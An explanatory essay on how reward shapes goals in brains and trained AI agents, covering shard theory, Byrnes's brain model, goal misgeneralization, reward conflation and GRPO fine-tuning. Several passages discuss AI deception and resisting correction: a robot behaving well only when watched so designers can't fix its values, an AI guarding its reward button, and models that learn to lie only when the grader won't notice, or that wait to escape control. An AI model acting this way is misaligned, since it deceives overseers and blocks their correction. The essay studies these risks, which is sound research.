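An agent that protects its goals does so whether or not other people share them. When a mother stays off heroin for the sake of her children, most of us share her goal and admire her refusal. Byrnes points out that this is the agent's perspective, and that a programmer who wrote the agent's reward function would see a problem if the agent edited it, because it is hard to predict what the agent would end up trying to do.

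Suppose the trash robot has learned to care about clear floors and throws away people's shoes, so its designers decide to penalize it for this. The robot foresees that the penalty will train it to leave shoes on the floor, which is worse than a clear floor by its current values. It therefore avoids throwing shoes away whenever the designers are watching. The same reasoning keeps a person off heroin, but here it prevents the designers from correcting a mistake.

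Such a robot might even want control of its reward button without caring about reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that an AI would probably want to secure the button so that nobody could use it to change its values in a way it would not endorse. So evidence that a learner won't wirehead is only partly reassuring. Its designers would want it to accept correction while its goals were wrong and to resist change once they were right, and they would need a way to tell which stage it had reached.

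## Human values as learned value functions: shard theory and Byrnes's two-part brain

Turner's argument about refusing drugs assumes a person who already cares about something, such as a dog. It doesn't explain how people come to care about anything. That is part of de Font-Reaulx's puzzle, since innate rewards such as sweetness seem too crude to produce a wish for friendship or justice. Shard theory and Byrnes's two-part picture of the brain both try to explain how learning could produce such values from crude rewards. Their evidence comes mostly from other people's experiments.

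### Shard theory and a friend's smile

Quintin Pope and Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, defining a shard as a learned influence on decisions that becomes active only in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Turner worked, gives a friend's smile as an example. A person tells a joke, and seeing the friend smile activates the person's reward system. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend and the idea of telling the joke. The next time the friend is nearby, these thoughts come more easily and pull the person toward the friend's company. Pope and Turner call this influence a friendship-shard.

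Credit assignment means working out which thoughts led to a reward. David Udell, a researcher on the project, suggests in *Shard Theory* (2022) that the brain may do this crudely, perhaps by strengthening everything that was active in the last 30 seconds but not before. This rule would strengthen the joke, but also a cough that came before it. Coughs don't reliably precede smiles, so the mistake would fade. Anything that regularly precedes smiles, such as the friend's company, a favorite café or being thought funny, would keep getting stronger. A learner trained on one simple reward would therefore come to value many things that went along with it, each in its own situations.

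Udell describes larger shards as if they were bargaining with one another. A student may turn down the most prestigious law school because she expects it to make her more egotistical, much as people refuse a drug that would change what they care about. He explains moral reasoning similarly. If one learned influence makes a child share her toys with her sister and another makes her keep what she has earned, she may look for a single rule that gives the right answer in both situations. A sense of justice could begin with that search. The search doesn't settle what the rule implies in unfamiliar situations, which would explain why people disagree so much about philosophers' strange thought experiments.

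This account of justice is plausible but speculative, and Udell himself thinks shard theory will probably not work out. He notes that people get better with age at recognizing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any new reward or punishment. A crude innate rule for assigning credit could not improve like this. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) argues that the theory's emphasis on situations resembles what psychologists know about conditioning but leaves out top-down influences, which may make learned values less tied to the situations where they began.

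### The learning and steering subsystems

*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026) presents Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. At first its output is useless, but it improves by learning. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains reactions that the genes specify in detail, some of which work without any learning. Mice, for instance, seem to have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead, as an attacking bird would.

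The Steering Subsystem also supplies the reward signal. Byrnes uses this to explain how a squirrel and a person can have similar learning machinery but want different things. A squirrel's brainstem might send a reward for burying nuts, and a person's might send one for gaining social status. He admits that this is oversimplified.

Byrnes argues that genes can't reward friendship directly, because the cortex forms its own concepts from experience and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will come to represent friendship. He thinks this is why the Steering Subsystem has its own sensory-processing areas, such as the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that receives visual input. Such a region can detect a simple pattern like a face or an expanding shadow, but it has no access to concepts like debt or popularity. Pope and Turner make the same argument about the fear of death, so both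 accounts assume that innate reward responds to simple signs.

In Byrnes's account, the friend's smile would work like this:

1. Innate circuits respond to the smiling face, and the Steering Subsystem sends a reward.
2. The value function raises its estimate of whatever led to the reward, such as having dinner with the friend.
3. When the person later considers how to spend an evening, the thought of dinner with the friend gets a high estimate and appeals to her.
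4. She calls the friend because she wants to have dinner with him, not because she is thinking about reward.

If the smile is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, three dinners raise the value of dinner to 0.875, just as three trials did for the light that preceded the juice. Her desire for the friend's company is therefore stored in the value function, which the smile trained.

The two accounts of the smile are more alike than their vocabularies suggest. Shard theory emphasizes many influences, each active in its own situations, while Byrnes emphasizes a single estimate of a whole plan. But a value function can also rate the same drink highly in a bar and poorly at breakfast, and a friendship-shard may become active when the person only thinks of her friend. Turner has also accepted a description of his view as a general learning algorithm plus some evolutionary nudges toward things like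 friendship.

The more important question is how much the genes have to specify. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes traces compassion, friendship, love, spite and the sense of fairness to innate drives. As evidence, he points to intelligent sociopaths, who understand other people well but seem to lack some of these drives. If general learning and an ordinary upbringing were enough to produce compassion, such people should be rare or badly raised. This argument is only suggestive, since he relies partly on people he has known. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, also gives the genes a large role, proposing that evolution gave the brain many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

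### Rewards for a thought

People are also pleased when a friend in another city has good news, even though they can't see the friend's face. Simple reward learning has trouble explaining this. Suppose that dinners with a friend have raised the value of the thought "my friend is happy" to 0.875. The friend then moves away and calls with good news. No smile follows, so there is no reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value falls to 0.44 after the first call, 0.22 after the second and 0.11 after the third. If people learned only this way, they would soon stop caring about friends they couldn't see.

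Byrnes answers that the reward signal itself can depend on what a person is thinking. When the person hears the good news, the belief that her friend is happy triggers a real reward, so the value stays high. In another of his examples, someone realizes that a confusing remark from an hour earlier was a compliment. The person gets a reward at that moment, even though nothing has happened in the outside world.

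This seems to contradict his claim that innate circuits can't recognize concepts. Byrnes proposes a solution in a paper on how unlabeled concepts become connected to innate reactions. Roughly, crude visual circuits react when a friend is present, and the brainstem directs the person's attention to him. The amygdala learns which patterns in the cortex accompany this reaction. Later, the thought of the friend produces a similar pattern, and the amygdala triggers the reaction even though the friend is absent. Byrnes offers this as a sketch. Finding such a link for a particular social emotion would be a substantial test of it.

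In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes splits the rewards from one such circuit into four kinds. Sympathy Reward depends on how a friend feels, and Approval Reward depends on how people we like or admire feel about us. Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward belong to the spiteful side of the same circuit.

Byrnes explains morality mainly through Approval Reward, which may also make people proud to refuse the pleasure machine. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans gets a faint version of this reward even when he wears them alone, by imagining his friends' reaction. Byrnes calls this feeling pride and thinks people may feel it thousands of times a day. The same person may feel proud when he mocks a stranger's skinny jeans. If his friends admire people who stand up against unfairness, he can come to value justice through the same reward, and to act on it when nobody is watching.

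Approval can keep a norm going, but someone has to approve of the behavior before others can enjoy the approval. Byrnes has suggested that norms may start from other causes and that approval then maintains them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives approval a larger part. It opens by arguing that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and so began the spread of norms. Neither view explains why people value fairness rather than some other rule their group might have approved of. Sympathy might explain it, if people notice that unfairness hurts someone they care about.

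### Christiano's objection and the heritability of values

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to this explanation of human wants in the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*. He thought that human brains do much more than search for behavior that earns reward, and that the brain's other processes strongly affect what people pursue. He said that the fear of death and the desire for one's children to succeed don't fit well with the theory that every desire comes from learning on an innate reward. He saw no real evidence for that theory, but he thought a more limited one, in which reward learning is one process among several, was more solid.

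Byrnes replied that reward isn't the only thing that matters but has an outsized effect on people's goals. His later work on social drives can account for one of Christiano's examples, since a parent who gets Sympathy Reward will want her child to do well. But a theorist who can add an innate drive for each unexplained desire can explain anything, so to answer Christiano properly, Byrnes would need evidence for each drive beyond the desire it is supposed to explain, such as a brain circuit whose damage removes sympathy and leaves other motives intact.

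Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, raised a different objection in October 2022. Twin studies show that people's values are partly heritable, and Miller argued that this counts against shard theory, which gives genes a small role in what people value. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary. Suppose political attitudes correlate at 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.4, assuming that identical twins don't have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins.

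Heritable values need not be innate, though. Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution is unlikely to have built it in. Genes may instead affect how fast a brain region learns, how its neurons first connect, or how rewarding something is. Suppose that, because of their genes, Ann's brain gives a smile a reward of 1 and Beth's gives it 0.5, and both value a quiet evening at home at 0.7. After many dinners with friends, Ann values such an evening at nearly 1 and Beth at nearly 0.5, so Ann goes out and Beth stays at home. Their preferences differ entirely because of their genes, even though both women learned them from experience.

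Miller's evidence rules out the idea that upbringing alone determines values, but not the idea that people learn their values from rewards that vary with their genes. Genes that affected people's opinions on particular questions without working through temperament, ability or sensitivity to reward would be stronger evidence against the second idea. Shard theorists would also have a better reply to Miller if they could predict which values should be the most heritable. If they can only explain the heritability figures afterward, twin studies don't support their theory either.

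### Goals that people make for themselves

Both accounts start with a reward that the person did not choose. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how people take up new goals, like finishing a maze or winning an invented game. In his model, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state, and it picks that state itself. It makes its choice by expected prediction error, the surprise it expects to get on the way. For a given goal, this comes to

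U = V − V̂

Here V is the value the agent would actually get by pursuing a goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that value. For a maze the agent has mastered, V and V̂ might both be 0.9, and for an impossible maze both are 0, so U is 0 in either case. If the agent could solve a maze but has underestimated its value, V might be 0.8 and V̂ 0.3. U is then 0.5, so the agent chooses that maze. As it learns, V̂ approaches V, U falls toward 0, and the agent moves on to another goal.

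Gershman cites a gambling study in which people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors. He also describes an experiment with four- and five-year-olds in a room with pencils on the wall, some within easy reach and others reachable only by jumping. Most children who were asked to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but children who were asked to play were more willing to jump. The children at play seem to have set themselves a harder goal than the task required.

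The model works better for games than for friendship. An old friend whose company is reliably good has a V and V̂ of 0.9, so U is 0, while a promising acquaintance with a V of 0.6 and a V̂ of 0.2 has a U of 0.4. An agent that followed U alone would always drop old friends for new ones. Gershman allows for a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, where α (alpha) is the weight on value. With these numbers, the agent chooses the old friend only if α is above about 0.57. An agent that pursues expected prediction error also still needs something innate, because its designer, or evolution, has to supply the rule for choosing goals.

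If reward is only evidence about what is worth having, as de Font-Reaulx argues, then someone who learned that her friend smiles at everyone could give the smile less weight. Under the crude version of shard theory, the smile would keep strengthening the same thoughts whatever she knew about it. Byrnes's thought-dependent rewards could also explain why she gives it less weight, because she would no longer believe that the smile meant affection. It would be easier to tell de Font-Reaulx's view from Byrnes's in a case where someone knows that a reward signal is misleading but still can't help being trained by it. The cocaine users who kept choosing a button they called worthless may be such a case.

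### Why Byrnes distrusts rewards for behavior

Most rewards in AI training depend only on what the system visibly does. Byrnes calls these rewards "behaviorist" and argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that they will eventually produce AI systems that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. He reasons that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying.

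Suppose an AI system gets a reward of 0 for honestly reporting a failure, 1 for a lie that the grader believes, and −1 for a lie that the grader catches. A system that is always honest averages 0. A system that lies only when it expects to succeed, and is right nine times in ten, averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per lie, so training will favor it. If the developers raised the penalty to 10, the average would fall to −0.1 and honesty would be the better policy. But if the system learns to predict the grader correctly 99 times in 100, its average rises to 0.89. A harsher penalty therefore favors honesty only until the system gets good enough at predicting which lies the grader will believe.

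Developers could also set up honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and punish the system when it takes them. Byrnes doubts that this would change the system's motivations. He compares the system to a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts. The prisoner would still leave if a riot left the gate open and the guards gone, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail without making him want to stay.

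The comparison assumes that the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. Whether it applies to an AI system depends on whether the system ever gets away with lying and how much of its training this affects. Byrnes's claim is mainly about a future kind of AI that would learn and plan like a brain. He accepts that his argument isn't airtight, because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the behavior that earns the most reward. He also thinks that training language models on human ratings has been fairly harmless so far, because most of their abilities come from learning to predict text. He is more worried about training them heavily on tasks with checkable answers, since models trained this way have often lied and cheated.

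Byrnes is interested in human social drives as a possible alternative because they reward people partly for what they are thinking. Someone with Approval Reward can feel ashamed of a theft that nobody will discover. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that many people expect kindness and deference to come naturally to an intelligent machine because they have Approval Reward themselves, and that a machine without it might be neither kind nor deferential. But he doesn't claim that copying it would make AI safe. A curiosity reward also depends on what happens inside the system, and he thinks it makes control harder. A system might also learn to think in ways that don't show up in whatever part of it the developers measure.

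### When a means becomes a reward

Developers can avoid writing a reward function by asking people which outcomes they prefer. But if Byrnes is right that human desires are stored in a learned value function, people will report what they have learned to value, and the AI will treat their answers as rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes this mistake with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she does it for her health and dislikes the taste, the assistant should look for a healthier dessert, but it will cook more vegetables if it concludes that she loves them.

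To show how much harm the mistake can do, Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that moves between three states. In the common state, it gets no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε (epsilon) of reaching an intermediate stage, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of M and returns it to the common state. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the stage and one at the goal. Its total reward is 99 over 102 steps, an average of 0.97. The worst it can do is stay at the stage forever, for an average of −1.

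The stage has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. Compared with the common state, its value is 100 − 1 − 2 × 0.97, or about 97.1, where the last part is the average reward the agent gives up during the two steps. The value of the goal is about 99.0. Now suppose that the AI learns a mistaken reward that mixes the two:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Marklund and colleagues call β (beta) the degree of conflation. When β is 0 the AI has learned the true reward, and when β is 1 it has mistaken value for reward entirely. An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward behaves as follows:

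| β | Mistaken average if it stays at the stage | Mistaken average if it moves on | What it does | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.97 | Moves on | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 | Moves on | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | Stays | −1 |
| 0.10 | 8.81 | 1.07 | Stays | −1 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 1.92 | Stays | −1 |

The error in the reward grows smoothly with β, but the outcome jumps from the best possible to the worst between β = 0.02 and β = 0.03. The goal gives a far larger reward than the stage, but the agent can visit the goal only about once in 102 steps, whereas it can collect the stage's reward at every step. The jump comes when β is roughly ε + 1/M, so a smaller error is enough to cause it as the goal becomes rarer and more valuable. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, in this example, any fixed, nonzero degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst outcome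 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

A person who confused the stage with the goal would have a chance to recover. Each step of waiting there would give a reward of −1 and lead nowhere, which is about 2 worse than her usual average, so negative prediction errors would lower the stage's value until she lost interest. The AI gets no such correction, because its training gives the reward for the stage every time. People can correct their judgments this way because those judgments come from a value function, an estimate that can adjust when it turns out to be wrong. Once developers have frozen that estimate as a reward function, it can no longer adjust.

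Marklund and colleagues also prove that a standard method of learning from people can produce the worst case, in which β is 1. The method, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows a person two short clips of behavior and assumes that she prefers the one with more reward. But if she also considers where each clip leads, she prefers the one with the higher total when the value of its final position is added to its reward. When the clips are single steps from the same starting point, the reward is the same in both, so her choice depends only on the difference in value between the two final positions. The method records this difference as reward. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value. In the three-state example, with ε at 0.01, learning from single steps leads the agent to stay at the stage whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01.

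Something similar happened when Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward was higher near the key. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could fail in the same way. To treat someone who washes their hands compulsively, therapists ask the patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. An AI that received reward for each short success, and none after the patient recovered, might never ask for more than a minute.

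The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems. They expect the problem to arise when a valuable goal is hard to revisit but a step toward it is easy to repeat. Many human goals fit this description. For example, a patient recovers once but can practice every day.

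## The 2022 argument that reward is not what a trained agent pursues

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner disputes the assumption that a trained agent maximizes whatever reward its developers give it. Marklund and colleagues made this assumption when they calculated the damage from a mistaken reward, and textbooks usually describe reinforcement learning this way too. Turner's argument starts from how one family of training methods uses the reward.

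### Reward as a multiplier

A policy-gradient method trains a policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ (theta). In each state s, the network gives every action a a probability, π(a|s). The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, waits until the agent has acted and then changes the parameters by this rule:

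θ ← θ + α × R × ∇log π(a|s)

Here α is the learning rate and R is the return that followed the action. The last term is the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the probability of that action the most.

Suppose that a robot has one parameter and two actions, picking up trash and wandering off. It picks up trash with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. The gradient for picking up trash is 1 − p, also 0.5. If the learning rate is 1 and the robot has just picked up some trash, the update depends on the reward as follows:

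| Reward | Change in θ | New probability of picking up trash |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | +1.0 | 0.73 |

The reward only scales the update. A reward of 2 has the same effect as a reward of 1 with twice the learning rate. The training program calculates the update after the robot has acted, so the robot never needs to receive the reward, and its network doesn't need to contain an estimate of it. The robot will keep picking up trash even if engineers delete the reward function when training ends.

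Many later methods subtract the agent's usual return from the multiplier, so that the update depends on how much better or worse than usual the agent did. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, also limits how far one update can change the policy.

### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A trash robot of this kind would rather have its reward button pressed in a dirty room than clean the room for no reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network.

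Turner argues that training doesn't generally produce such agents. As in the example of the friend's smile, reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. When someone goes out for pizza with friends, the reward strengthens a thought about reward only if she had one, such as "this pizza is going to be so rewarding."

Similarly, when a person presses the button to reward the trash robot, its network is probably processing trash and trash cans, so the update strengthens its responses to them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. But knowing this doesn't give it a reason to press the button, since training has never strengthened decisions made in order to get the button pressed.

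Turner rejects the objection that training should favor agents that pursue reward because it favors whatever gets the most reward. By the same reasoning, he argues, evolution would have produced animals that pursue the spread of their genes, which it did not. He also points out that training for reward equally trains for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets a reward only for reaching the one red object in the room, training favors reaching red things as much as it favors pursuing reward.

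Turner also thinks designers should see reward as a schedule for strengthening some behavior, which gradually builds habits of thought into the network, rather than as a rating of how good an outcome is, as they often do. Engineers already use reward to strengthen behavior when they give an agent small rewards for steps on the way to a goal. For example, someone who rewards a robot for moving toward the trash can doesn't value the movement itself.

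Turner has narrowed the essay twice. The original version said that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. In November 2022 he wrote that this is not true in general, and changed the text to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't plan.

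### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration that reward doesn't determine an agent's goal is older than the essay. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

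This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches reward in training but not in new situations. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. Their agent still played well. In training, getting the coin and getting to the end had earned exactly the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which goal its designers meant.

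The two goals are easy to separate in training. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result. But when they scattered the training coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level, the agent learned to get coins placed anywhere. Designers can add this variety only if they have thought of the wrong goal in advance, which is easier in a simple game than in most tasks people want AI systems to do.

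How often an agent gets the coin is also a poor measure of what it pursues, because it can run into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down forever with the coin to its left. A second agent kept learning in the test levels without any reward information there and learned to go for the coin. So an agent can correct its goal without new rewards if its training method makes better use of the old ones.

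A low score could also mean that the agent can't cope with unfamiliar levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a check for this. The researchers also scored their agents by the unintended goal, which they had never used in training, on levels where it conflicted with the intended one. The agents that failed at the intended goal did well by this second score, and they played capably on ordinary levels. As a remedy, the paper proposes training agents to minimize their worst shortfall from the best possible score. An agent that runs past the coin falls far short on levels where the coin has moved, so this training should concentrate on those levels, as long as some are available.

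Predicting which goal an agent will learn would be more useful than discovering it afterward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained agents in mazes to find objects of a particular color and shape, some with one goal and others with two in sequence. They propose that a few hidden variables, which change predictably during training, can describe an agent's goals. The idea comes from psychologists' models of conditioning.

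The classic model of this kind, by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, also explains blocking. Each feature of an object has a strength, and the strengths of all the features present grow until they add up to the reward. Suppose that finding a red ball gives a reward of 1. If both strengths grow at the same rate, red and ball each reach 0.5. The goal then changes to a red cube. Red starts at 0.5 and cube at 0, and each gains half of the missing 0.5, so red ends at 0.75 and cube at 0.25. This agent should prefer a red pyramid to a blue cube. An agent trained only on red cubes would have 0.5 for each feature and no preference. On this account, two agents that both reliably find red cubes can have different goals because of what they learned earlier.

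These experiments support Turner's point that training strengthens whatever goes along with reward. They are weaker evidence that a more capable agent won't pursue reward itself, because an agent couldn't learn from CoinRun that it is in training or that someone is scoring it. We also can't tell whether the agent wants to reach the end or has only acquired a strong tendency to run right.

### Disagreements about words

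Some commenters on *Reward is not the optimization target* accepted Turner's main point but disputed that it was new. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that it was already in "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper he wrote with Chris van Merwijk and others. The paper distinguishes the base objective, which training uses to select a system, from the objective that the trained system may come to pursue. Hubinger said the paper was "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to make an agent that optimizes a specified reward function. Van Merwijk thought the essay's basic point was "entirely contained" in the paper. Another commenter quoted a 2019 report by Eric Drexler that described rewards as signals that guide training rather than as sources of value to the agent.

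Turner replied that it was a mistake to call reward an objective at all, because the term encourages people to think of the trained agent as pursuing reward. Van Merwijk asked what difference this makes, since people who agree that reward affects the agent only by changing its parameters will make the same predictions whether or not they call it an objective. He is right, so this part of the dispute is about words.

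Talking about the target of "the agent" can still mislead people, because it could mean the target of the learning algorithm or of the policy it produces. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, suggested naming the two separately. Turner describes a later exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, whose slides he took to mean that trained policies maximize reward. A commenter wondered whether Bengio had meant only that training searches for policies that get as much reward as possible, but Turner was fairly sure that he had meant the policies. The slides might have been clear on this point if Ngo's two terms had been in common use.

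Ngo also thought Turner went too far in telling designers to stop looking for rewards that are safe to maximize. If designers reward an agent for lying, they will tend to get a less honest agent, so it is still reasonable to work on better rewards. Turner agreed about obvious cases like this but doubted more ambitious schemes for improving rewards, since we know little about which rewards produce which ways of thinking.

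### Would training find the reward?

Christiano replied that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get it more reward than trying to do the task. Gradient descent, which adjusts the system's parameters step by step during training, should therefore come to favor choosing actions for their expected reward.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, explained when this advantage should matter. If reward and task differ only in a rare situation, such as one where the AI system could seize control of its reward, the system may never encounter that situation during training. But in practice they differ a little almost everywhere. A model trained on human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer the rater will prefer.

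Turner answered that training can only strengthen what the agent does. Quintin Pope made the same point to Wei Dai, a commenter who imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input, gets curious about the number and considers trying to increase it. Dai expected training to nudge the agent toward deciding that this was a good idea. Pope replied that the algorithm isn't that clever, and that if the agent never tries to increase the number, there is nothing to strengthen.

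A small calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose that an agent sometimes just does the task, for an average reward of 0.90, and sometimes reasons about what the grader will reward, for an average of 0.93. It does the second in a fraction p of its tasks, and the parameter θ sets p by the same formula as in the robot example. The average change in θ per update is then

α × p(1 − p) × (0.93 − 0.90)

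With a learning rate of 1, the number of updates before the agent reasons about the grader half the time depends on how often it does so at the start:

| Share of tasks at the start | Updates needed to reach half |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 440 |
| 1% | about 3,600 |
| 0.1% | about 34,000 |
| 0 | never |

Training pushes an agent toward the strategy that earns more reward, as Christiano and Finnveden expect. But the push is very weak when the agent rarely uses that strategy, and absent if it never does, as Turner and Pope say.

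Christiano doubted that the bottom row describes a real network, since a real network doesn't switch between two finished strategies. He asked why Turner wasn't surprised that GPT-3, an early large language model, learned to use the meanings of words. If it began with only statistical associations between words, the same argument would seem to imply that it could never start to think about meaning. Turner replied that a model learning to predict text is trained on the correct next word even if it gave that word a low probability, whereas an agent learning from reward is scored only on what it tried. He also argued that an agent has to tell exits from walls to get through a maze, so training will build that distinction into the network, but the agent doesn't need to know anything about where its reward is stored.

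Turner's reply works well for mazes, where the reward depends only on reaching the exit. It works less well for Finnveden's case, because an agent rated by people gains something from representing the rater in almost every task. The agent doesn't have to discover a reward button first, because some of the answers it already gives happen to flatter the rater, and training can reinforce them.

Byrnes took a position between the two, and thought the essay should claim that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward. In an agent's first examples, reward and task usually go together, so it might come to want the task, the reward or both. If it wants the task and understands its situation, it may avoid cases where reward and task differ, much as people avoid addictive drugs. Byrnes conceded that Finnveden's point holds when other things are equal, but thought other features of training,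 such as the penalty many methods put on complicated solutions, could outweigh a small difference in reward. If reasoning about the grader adds 0.05 to the penalty and earns only 0.03 more reward, training will favor doing the task.

The main thesis of Turner's essay is the strong claim that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not primarily value reward. Near the end, Turner writes that we can't rule out agents that strongly value it, but that this isn't the inevitable default. The evidence supports this second statement, which is close to Byrnes's weaker claim that they "won't necessarily" value reward. To say more in either direction, we would need to know how often a particular agent already reasons about reward and how much it would gain by doing so more.

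### Agents that plan

Turner accepts one clear exception, a theoretical agent called AIXI. It is defined to consider every world a computer could simulate and take the action with the highest expected reward, so it does pursue reward. Nobody could build it, since it would need unlimited computation, and Turner doubts that advanced AI will come from agents explicitly programmed to search for reward.

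Less extreme planners are more realistic. As with the blueberry in the maze, a planner that scores plans by predicted reward will pursue a reward it has never received, while one that relies on its learned value function may not. Turner's point that training strengthens only what the agent has done doesn't apply to a planner that predicts reward, because it can find a rewarding plan it has never tried.

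Many systems combine the two. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, looks ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from the positions where it stops. Suppose the network rates capturing a queen at 0.8 and a quiet move at 0.6. With little search, the program takes the queen. With more search, it may find that the opponent can force a win after the capture, replace the 0.8 with 0 and play the quiet move. The more it searches, the more its choice depends on the rules for winning and the less on its network's learned estimates. Turner doesn't think this makes AlphaZero a reward optimizer, because its network supplies most of the judgment. Critics reply that search would eventually correct every error in the network. The disagreement is partly about the word "optimizer" and partly a factual one about how much search a given system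 does when it acts.

AlphaZero would not tamper with its reward even with unlimited search. It searches only chess positions, and its reward depends on how the game ends, so no sequence of moves it can consider involves changing the computer it runs on. A system can plan to tamper with its reward only if its model of the world includes whatever produces that reward.

A model-free method can also produce a network that tracks reward on its own. Suppose one of two levers pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and they sometimes swap. A network with memory that receives its recent choices and rewards as inputs can learn to work out which lever is better. If it is 95 percent sure the left lever is better, the odds are 19 to 1. Each loss on the left is four times as likely if the left lever is the worse one, so the odds fall to about 4.8, then 1.2, then 0.3. After three losses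 in a row, the network should switch to the right lever. A policy-gradient method trained the network, but it can make this switch without any change to its parameters. It uses reward as information about which lever to pull. It would be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense only if it also chose reward over doing its task, which it can't do in this game because getting reward is the task.

Turner mentions two conditions under which reward might become more important to an agent. The first is training on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Thinking about exits helps only with mazes, but thinking about reward could help with every task. He adds that training would strengthen the agent's tendency to do the rewarded activities just as much. The second condition is starting from a pretrained language model, which changes what the agent can think about before its first reward.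 In 2022 he wrote that he had not yet tried to analyze this case, and he has since revised that part of his argument.

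## Reinforcement fine-tuning of language models compared with dopamine learning

Turner left pretrained language models out of his 2022 argument, but developers now routinely train them with rewards. Such a model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement fine-tuning then trains it further with rewards. Before its first reward, the model can already write code, solve many math problems and describe what cheating is. The CoinRun agent began training with none of this knowledge.

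### One training step

One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a policy-gradient method in which each action is the choice of the next token. For a math question, one step goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, say eight. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
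2. A grader gives each answer a reward. In recent work such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), the grader is a program that follows fixed rules, for example giving 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. This gives the answer's advantage.
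4. The program adjusts the model's parameters. Every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely in its context, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

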